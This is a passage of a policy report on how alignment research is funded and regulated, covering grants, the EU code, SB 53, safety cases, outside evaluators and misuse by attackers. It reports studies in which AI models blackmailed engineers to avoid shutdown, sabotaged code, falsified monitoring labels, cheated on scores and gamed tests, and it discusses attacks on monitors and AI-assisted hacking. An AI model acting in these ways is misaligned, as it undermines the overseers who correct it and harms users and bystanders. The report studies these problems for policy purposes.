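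The second claim is weaker for open-weight models, because a deployer can retrain those itself. Retraining may even be cheap for small models, as experiments described below suggest. But a clinic would need someone who knew what to look for, and few clinics employ such a person.

Correcting a problem in the model itself reaches far more people than correcting it in one deployer's product. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of its safety examples were ordinary chats in which the model used no tools. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that these examples had been enough for chatbots but not for agents. Anthropic could fill that gap for all its customers in the next model, which no single customer could have done.

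A defect in a widely used model is more dangerous than a careless deployer because it can affect every deployer at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% risk of a serious failure in a given year. If the risks are independent, about ten hospitals fail in a typical year and the others can help. If all the hospitals depend on one model with a 1% chance each year of failing from a hidden defect, there are no failures in most years, but when the model fails, all 1,000 hospitals fail together. The average number of failures is the same, but no health service could plan for 1,000 simultaneous failures the way it plans for ten separate ones.

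However, corrections do not reach open-weight copies that people have already downloaded or customers who stay on an older version. They can also have side effects that spread as widely as the corrections themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested fixes for ten kinds of misbehaviour and found that scores for following instructions fell with every fix, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. Each fall was within the margin of error, but ten falls out of ten are unlikely to be due to chance.

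### Why companies may spend too little

Suppose an alignment method would cost $20 million to develop and would prevent $60 million of harm across the industry. A developer with a quarter of the market would prevent $15 million of that harm in its own products. If customers rewarded it for half of this, it would gain $7.5 million, which is $12.5 million less than the development cost, so it would not develop the method, even though society would be $40 million better off. Economists use the same reasoning to justify public funding of basic science.

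The developer in this example loses money because rivals can copy its method without paying. Kutasov and colleagues, for instance, hope other laboratories will apply techniques like theirs, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues published the code for their *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. A company could keep its methods secret to preserve an advantage, but then its rivals' models would stay less safe. The developer also gets no payment from the strangers its models would otherwise have harmed. A law that made developers pay for harm would give them a reason to protect strangers but would not stop rivals from copying, so even perfect liability rules would leave some case for public funding.

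The obvious objection is that companies already do this research. Anthropic staff or fellows produced most of the results in this section. Customers do not want an agent that sabotages their work, so a company that fixes the problem can expect to sell more.

Companies have good reason to fix problems that buyers can see, but misalignment is often hard to see, and an easy fix can hide it. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on scenarios much like a test lowered its score for misbehaviour on that test without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. Anthropic had used such training in two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A customer comparing the two models' blackmail scores would have seen little difference. To its credit,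 Anthropic published these results, but if buyers must rely on sellers to disclose such findings, some sellers will gain by withholding them.

The argument shows the direction of the error but not its size. Nearly all research, including work on vaccines and computer security, benefits people who did not pay for it. The strongest candidates for public money are therefore the parts of alignment research that do not help sell products, such as independent audits, tests for rare failures, and work on problems that current models do not yet have.

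### What recent effort has bought

*Teaching Claude Why* offers some of the best evidence that alignment training can work. Earlier research had shown that models from several developers would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues tried to train such behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that misbehaved in 22% of tests involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar situations, which reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

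A much smaller set of examples, in which a human user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice, did just as well. It contained only 3 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), compared with 85 million for the test-like scenarios. In the last step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. This step made a large difference; without it, the rate was 19%. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate audit, so it had learned more than how to pass one test. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

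These are large effects from modest amounts of data, but the scenarios were fictional and Anthropic was testing its own models. According to the paper, the methods also would not stop a model from learning to game its rewards where training encourages it. Anthropic has used the methods in every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards, including Opus 4.6, the model in the Melbourne gym case. If that user's account is accurate, training that nearly eliminated blackmail in tests did not prevent the model from removing a stranger from a waitlist.

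Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, noted the same weakness in December 2026, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, in which some kinds of training carried over much better than others, but it means a funder should give little weight to improvements on the scenarios a method was trained on, and much more to results in situations its designers did not have in mind.

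### Research done by AI

More funding does little if a field has no one left to hire. Wen and colleagues wrote that human researchers were the bottleneck in alignment, with far more promising directions than people to pursue them. They responded by building AI agents, which outperformed human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it.

Chen and colleagues tried the approach on ten measurable failures, including deception, breaches of privacy and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open-weight model with two to seven billion parameters. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For every failure, the best method also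 beat the original model on a test the agents never saw, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the team also paid 28 experienced researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the humans closed 20%.

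The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so benefits from luck. But an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than one researcher's eight-hour day, though computing time for the training would be extra.

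In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the fully trained version that Anthropic released. Although the early version had already received some alignment training, the result suggests that for failures with a good test, progress may soon depend more on computing power than on the supply of experts.

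Many important failures have no good test, and somebody has to judge which research on them is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models make that judgement. Experienced safety researchers scored AI-written research proposals from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals that researchers had scored confidently and at least two points apart. Human researchers matched the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way.

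Grant-makers should worry about the human figures too. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. The 77% applies to pairs selected because the difference seemed large, so a panel choosing between two decent applications would probably do worse. One simple remedy could be to have reviewers discuss their disagreements before they settle their scores. Discussion, together with dropping the judgements that reviewers felt less sure of, raised agreement to 68%.

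Automating alignment research could make poor judgement more harmful. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents doing this research could produce a catastrophically misleading safety assessment even if none of them was trying to deceive anyone. The agents share training data and often the same underlying model, and their human supervisors share blind spots. A hundred studies may therefore repeat one mistake, and a reviewer who treats them as independent will be far too confident.

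There are early signs that automated alignment research is hard to check. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at the research organisation Arcadia Impact. A single run generated a couple of hundred batches of jargon-heavy code changes, and people who read the logs often came away with wrong impressions. Some agents cheated when told to raise a score. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that reran the same method in the hope of a lucky result, and none of these became a winning method. Their safeguards worked because they could rely on an objective test.

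So outside funding can advance alignment research, but its best uses have changed. Researchers funded to find another fix for sycophancy in a small model now compete with agents that cost $4 an hour. The money is better spent on new tests, independent checks on automated research, and access for outside auditors, which are harder to get from the market and make the agents more useful. The British test of Mythos 5 is a good precedent because a publicly funded body found behaviour that the developer then had to investigate.

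### Whose intentions count

Funding alignment research does not settle what a model should be aligned with. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes three concepts that researchers call alignment and argues that work promoting one can be "actively counterproductive" for another. It attributes these conflicts to disagreements over which threats matter and which values should guide the work.

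Training a model not to help whistleblowers could make it better aligned by one standard and worse by another. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Anthropic presented cases in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified AI-monitoring labels and coached whistleblowers. Assisting fraud is clearly a failure, but an employer and a member of the public might disagree about whether helping a whistleblower is one.

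Whoever writes a model's guiding document has great influence over the resulting model. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on material about such a document before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values if the earlier material described different documents. Better techniques of this kind give more power to the document's writer, usually an employee of the developer. Lange draws attention to systems that advance the developer's interests at the user's expense, for example because their training rewards engagement.

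*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) concludes that alignment is fundamentally a problem of governance. A system may have a well-specified goal and be easy to inspect, yet still serve one group to the detriment of another. LaCroix would therefore ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is sacrificed to achieve this, and would let affected communities contest the answer.

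This is a good reason to attach conditions to public money, but not to withhold it. Developers, users and strangers can all agree that a model should not break into a company's systems during a test or invent facts that a source does not support. A funder can pay for work on such failures without first settling on a theory of values. Social bias, another of the ten failures in the August study, is more contentious because people disagree about what a fair text looks like. For such work, a government could require grantees to publish the standard they train towards and their reasons for it, so that critics can respond to specific choices.

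### When the user means harm

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn about well-aligned agents in malicious hands. This is a strong objection if alignment means obedience, but most developers aim for something else, and the advice experiment shows the difference. In its training data, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the AI gave advice that followed its constitution instead of simply helping. Training on these examples made the model itself less likely to blackmail anyone. The same examples can therefore improve both alignment and resistance to misuse.

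A model cannot refuse a harmful plan it cannot recognise, as with the phishing emails. Open-weight models pose a further problem because people who download them can retrain them. If half an hour on one chip can make a small model more honest, a similar effort could presumably make it less so. Methods that control what a model knows may hold up better than methods that shape how it behaves. Researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog have studied one such method, modular pretraining, which confines knowledge with both peaceful and dangerous uses to separate parts of a model. A developer can then switch those parts off for users who do not need them.

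## Institutions that fund or require alignment work

Governments can support alignment by funding researchers or by requiring developers to show, at their own expense, that their models are safe. Britain runs a large grant fund for alignment research. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that place requirements on developers, while the White House has so far relied on companies' promises.

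### Who pays for the research

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests new models and does its own research. In July 2025 it also launched the Alignment Project, a fund for researchers elsewhere. The fund started with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 the total had passed £27 million, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). The UK government's grant notice, *The Alignment Project*, lists other backers, including Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences.

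The UK AI Security Institute reports that the fund's first round supported more than 60 projects with up to £1 million each. The average grant was about £450,000. The institute's *Our priority research areas* lists two goals for the fund: designing AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, and stopping such actions when a system does attempt them. Researchers call the second goal AI control, and it would still be useful if alignment failed.

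*UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reported that more than 800 applications for those grants came from 466 institutions. About one in 13 succeeded. Wen and colleagues described human researchers as the bottleneck in alignment, but this fund turned away over 700 proposals. Some were surely weak, and nobody has published how many of the rejected proposals reviewers considered worth funding. A finance ministry could judge the value of a second round better from that number than from the total number of applications.

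The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, mainly tests models. It is part of the Commerce Department and replaced the US AI Safety Institute. CGTN (2026) quoted its plan to evaluate models before release and conduct "targeted research". In May 2026 it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science, gave £59 million to a programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees. Private donors spend similar amounts. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, planned to spend about $40 million through a single call for technical safety proposals.

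These sums are small next to investment in AI itself. The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, more than 800 times as much. The first figure covers grants to outside researchers from one fund, and leaves out the institute's own staff and every company's alignment team. The second is capital that one company hoped to raise for all its work, some of which would be safety research. The comparison therefore shows how little money outside researchers have compared with a single developer, but not what share of the industry's effort goes to alignment.

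Developers probably spend more on alignment than all these funders together, but outsiders cannot check. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed publishing how it allocates its computing power and said it would let outside evaluators monitor the figures. Yet when the research organisation METR studied Anthropic that autumn, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing between capabilities and safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR had not yet reached a conclusion on the split. Even an honest figure would depend on what counts as safety work, since training an agent to stay within its permissions makes it both safer and a better product.

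### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that could spread across the market. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that declines, as Meta did when the code appeared, must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

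Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer first writes a framework explaining how it will assess risks and what level of risk it will accept. For each model, it must then consider at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct the model or shut it down. Alignment research is most directly relevant to loss of control.

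The developer tests the model, estimates each risk and decides whether the total risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. It sends a report explaining its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, normally before release. Outside evaluators must usually test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. After release, the developer keeps monitoring the model and reports serious incidents. For its most capable models, it updates the report at least every six months.

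California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies more on public disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer chooses its own standards, but it violates the act if it breaks its published framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The act also protects employees who report dangers.

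SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their models, which the EU's rules address mainly through a model's release. A large developer must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from this internal use. The incidents it must report include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

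New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, originally went further than California's SB 53. Amendments brought it close to the California law, though it keeps a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

| Rules | Developers covered | Time to report a serious incident | Maximum fine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
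| EU AI Act and code | Those whose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Enforceable from August 2026 |
| SB 53 | Those training with more than 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
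| RAISE Act | Large developers, defined much as in California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The American laws set a high threshold for harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An agent removing a stranger from a gym's waitlist falls far below that threshold, as do the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. A developer could therefore comply with SB 53 while its models regularly misbehaved in small ways, even though small failures are the best available evidence about how a larger one might happen.

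### Promises at the White House

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator does the same, and an independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

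The accord had no deadlines until the White House published some on December 3. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same day, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

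An auditor could therefore start work a month before there is a minimum standard to audit against. The companies will also write those standards themselves, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. Still, the accord commits Meta, which would not sign the EU's code, to outside scrutiny of its models' alignment. That scrutiny could be useful if the auditors' findings become public, but the published commitments contain no promise to release them.

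Amodei, who signed the accord for Anthropic, called it only "a start", Basu reported. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November 2026, he outlined a law that would go further. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and host evaluators inside the company, and the government could block training runs it considered too dangerous. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

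The power to block training would be a large change. SB 53 lets a developer train and release any model whose risks it is willing to describe in public. The European Commission can demand that a company withdraw a dangerous model from the market, but the company may already have used it internally for months. The waiting period is the part most closely tied to alignment, because a misaligned model that helps train its successor could pass on its faults, or miss the successor's own faults, before anyone had examined the successor properly.

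### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators have long required them from operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms, and a reviewer looks for the weakest step in the argument. As well as listing the tests a system has passed, the operator must explain why passing them makes an accident unlikely.

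If a developer wants a model to write much of its internal code and has to argue that the model will not sabotage it, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out several kinds of argument it could use. The developer could argue that the model is unable to do serious damage. This is the simplest claim to test, but it stops being true as models improve. The developer could instead argue that monitors would catch any sabotage in time, and support this by having people attack the monitors. Bot Mutiny reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research did this inside OpenAI for three weeks and found vulnerabilities in how the company monitored its own agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, though METR has not verified this.

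The developer could also argue that the model is able to commit sabotage but has no tendency to do so. This claim depends on alignment research, and it is the hardest to support because some models recognise when they are being tested. As models become more capable, developers will have to rely more on monitoring and on evidence of good tendencies. A legal duty to produce a convincing safety case would therefore create demand for alignment research without a government having to choose projects.

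Anthropic's reports on risks from its own models are close to safety cases. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible", and METR read both the full and the redacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In May 2026 METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

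### What an outside evaluator can see

Evaluators' access varies greatly. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR had ten business days to test the model. But METR's preliminary assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

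METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which matters for safety because a developer that moves faster has less time to examine each model. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), they did not try out unreleased models or ask to.

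METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the multiple were 1.3 or 3. Its main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, but other analyses of the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR's judgement therefore rested partly on other evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say where its findings depended on redacted material, but could not publish that material.

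A committee of British MPs asked about the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic. In a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to supply the unredacted report. White said the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, but accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

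Publishing a faster way to train models would help rivals and speed up the race that Amodei wants to slow. That is a reasonable ground for keeping the evidence from the public, but a weaker one for keeping it from every public body. METR's staff read the material under an agreement, and vetted officials at the UK AI Security Institute or the EU's AI Office could do the same. At present they would need Anthropic's permission or a law that gave them access.

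Even so, METR's access led to a correction that the public could not have made. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. According to Brinsa, in the fuller text that METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

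An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has reason to be careful about criticising it. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company. Bot Mutiny adds that, by METR's own account, criticising redactions could affect its future access. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, mostly on a single question, which suggests that Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would be tight for a full review of a new model unless the evaluators were already inside the company when the period began.

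### Paperwork, large firms and subsidies

Critics complain that these measures test a company's paperwork more than its models' behaviour. This is largely true of SB 53 and the accord, under which a developer can publish a careful framework, follow it exactly and still release a model that nobody outside has tested properly. The EU's code is better in this respect because it normally requires outside evaluation, and the British test of Mythos 5 and the attacks on OpenAI's monitors also examined behaviour. Documents are still useful, because METR could not have found the flaw in the February report if Anthropic had not written down its argument. But a legislature that wants evidence about behaviour should pay for testers and give them a right of access, which neither American law does.

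Another complaint is that such rules protect the companies that ask for them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Compliance costs do weigh more heavily on smaller developers. If tests, reports and lawyers cost $10 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while one with $50 million would spend 20%. SB 53 reduces this disadvantage by applying its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, who would spend less than 2% of it on the same work. A start-up that builds on someone else's model has no duties under SB 53.

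Sacks's objection is stronger against licensing than against reporting. If a government can block a training run, established companies with lobbyists and former officials on staff will probably be better at getting approval. The waiting period is harder to describe as capture, because it would first delay whichever company had the strongest model, giving competitors time to catch up. Congress could also limit the risk of capture by exempting developers well behind the frontier and giving decisions to officials who are barred from moving straight to jobs at a laboratory.

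Public grants draw the opposite criticism, that they are too generous to developers. A company raising $30 billion can afford to find out whether its models are safe, and taxpayers do not usually pay for a drug company's trials. The comparison with drug trials is fair for work on a developer's own products, which the law should require. It is less fair for general methods, which rivals can copy, and for independent checks, which lose much of their value if the company being checked chooses the questions. Geoffrey Irving, the UK AI Security Institute's chief scientist, called alignment "under-resourced" when the UK government launched the Alignment Project.

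A levy would answer much of this criticism. Britain's financial regulator covers its costs with fees from the firms it supervises. A government could charge large AI developers in the same way and let a public body award the grants. The Alignment Project has a similar arrangement, but contributions are voluntary. OpenAI provides about a fifth of the money and could decline to contribute to the next round. The institute that runs the fund also tests OpenAI's models. With a compulsory levy, it would not have to worry that a critical test result might lead OpenAI to stop funding the research.

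## The case for preventing misuse first

People who would put misuse first point out that criminals and governments already use AI for fraud, break-ins and sexual imagery, and that the worst future cases involve biological or chemical weapons. They argue that the other approaches leave these users largely free to act. A levy on developers could pay for more research on whether models do what their users intend, but a model that does so will also help a fraudster. A bank that supervises its own staff well still has no control over a stranger running a model at home.

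### What malicious users already do

Much of the evidence comes from developers, who can see what their customers ask for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Suspected state-sponsored groups, spyware vendors and ordinary criminals ran these operations, which ranged from a network of fake dating apps to systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. According to Basu's *Anthropic report* (2026), an Iran-linked operation used Claude to help target US naval forces. A year earlier, Anthropic (2025) listed a romance-scam bot and services that supplied synthetic identities.

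These reports prove that misuse happens but are a poor guide to how common each kind is. Anthropic chose notable and novel cases, and says they are not typical. The 2026 report has 37 pages on cyber operations and four on scams and fraud, but those page counts don't measure their relative frequency.

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that about 560 of them had used AI to make malware or other offensive tools. The count leaves out attackers whom Anthropic missed and everyone who used another company's model. It also doesn't show how many of the 560 could have made the tools without AI. Anthropic thinks the main danger is that attackers can work faster, and against more targets, with fewer resources. The Next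 Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* summarises this as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". A familiar attack hurts its victim as much as a new one, but defenders are more likely to know how to stop it.

Making sexual imagery with AI takes no skill. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X made large-scale use of its built-in AI, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs that people had posted into explicit ones. Rescorla (2026) notes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that Grok did not effectively restrict such requests.

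The argument about weapons depends more on forecasts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry and at troubleshooting laboratory work. Rescorla says the added risk depends on whether attackers mainly lack knowledge and on how much of it a model can supply. AI could help an attacker more with chemical and biological weapons, where laboratory technique is a bigger obstacle, than with nuclear weapons, where the material is much harder to get than the knowledge. AISI's results don't prove that a novice with a chatbot would succeed in a real laboratory, but an attack could kill so many people that a government has good reason to act before the question is settled.

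### The model, the account and the target

Developers can make a model less useful to attackers by leaving dangerous material out of its training data, training it to refuse certain requests, and filtering its inputs and outputs. They can also control access by checking customers' identities, monitoring accounts, and releasing a model to trusted groups first. Other organisations can strengthen the defences an attacker must still get past after using AI, such as a bank's payment checks.

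Rescorla mentions a Swiss businessman who transferred several million francs after fraudsters cloned his business partner's voice. A voice-cloning company could have required proof of the speaker's consent before copying a voice, verified its customers, and investigated any account that cloned dozens of voices. The businessman's bank could have held the transfer until somebody confirmed it by calling the partner on a known number. The bank's check would work even if the fraudsters had run their own software or hired a good impressionist.

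Narayanan and Kapoor also favour account monitoring. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes the usual sequence: detection tools or outside partners flag an account, investigators examine what its owner was doing, and the company bans the account and uses what it learned to improve its safeguards. A banned fraudster still intends to commit fraud, so how much a ban prevents depends largely on what other tools are available.

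Staged release lets defenders, such as software makers, begin repairs before attackers have an equally good tool. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to Anthropic's Mythos model and reported that the model found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox.

### Limiting capabilities as a separate goal

*Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers are wrong to treat preventing dangerous uses as part of alignment, as they usually do. Alignment depends on context, because the same answer can be right in a classroom and dangerous elsewhere, and often the only evidence of the context is what the user says. The paper defines capability control as setting hard limits that hold in every context, even when someone is trying to defeat them. Its example is detailed guidance on making human pathogens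 more lethal, which a model should give to nobody.

Proponents also distinguish suppressing a capability from removing it. A model trained to refuse still has knowledge it could reveal, unlike a model that never acquired it. Current tests often cannot tell the two apart, so a developer may believe it has removed a capability that it has only suppressed. Funders who accept the argument should therefore pay for tests that can establish a capability's absence, as well as for better refusals.

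One objection is that a fully aligned model would need no such limits, because it would decline on its own to help with an attack. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that attackers exploit the model's reliance on context, so developers need a backstop for when its judgement fails. Another objection is that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected to remove cleanly. Vaccine research and pathogen design draw on the same virology, and a model may be able to work out a missing piece from harmless ones. Siddiqui and colleagues concede much of this, but argue that making dangerous knowledge harder to extract would still stop most attackers, who have limited time and money.

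That answer is convincing when the threat is a lone fraudster, but less so when it is a state's hacking unit. The bigger difficulty is that few capabilities are harmful in every context. Making a pathogen more lethal is a good candidate for a total ban, but finding a flaw in a program is the same task whether the person means to exploit it or repair it. A developer that wants to help defenders find flaws therefore has to consider who is asking, so it still has to control access.

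### What Moonshot removed from Kimi

The Beijing company Moonshot has tested how much removing training data reduces a model's hacking skills. Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026, it removed cyber-related material from the training text and the reinforcement-learning exercises, while keeping general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the cuts. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

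The cuts doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. A model that is very good at writing and understanding software can apparently work out much of hacking without being trained on it, as the second objection to capability control would predict.

Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7% on the same test, so the cuts achieved that aim on that test by moving Kimi from just above its rival to just below. However, a developer that promises only to stay behind the most dangerous model available can release a more dangerous model every time a competitor does.

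AISI tested the released model on simulated corporate networks and found it comparable to Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only under tight controls. On a small network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, too small a difference to be meaningful. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi refused none of the tasks. The results establish that removing the data still left a capable hacking tool, which anyone with enough computing power can now run. Whether Kimi could get into a well-run bank remains unknown, because the networks had no human defenders and neither model broke into the hardest one.

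### What publishing the weights does to access controls

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer see who is using the model, ban them, add a filter when it discovers a weakness, or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the loss of these options permanent. Refusals also offer little protection, because people with the weights can often train them away. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore consider control of the training data the most robust defence for open-weight models, which makes Moonshot's modest result discouraging.

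Open-weight models also limit what access controls on closed models can achieve. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that the gap has broadly held since then, because Mythos 5 dates from June and Kimi's weights from November. Carefully controlling a closed model therefore keeps a given level of hacking ability from the general public for roughly half a year.

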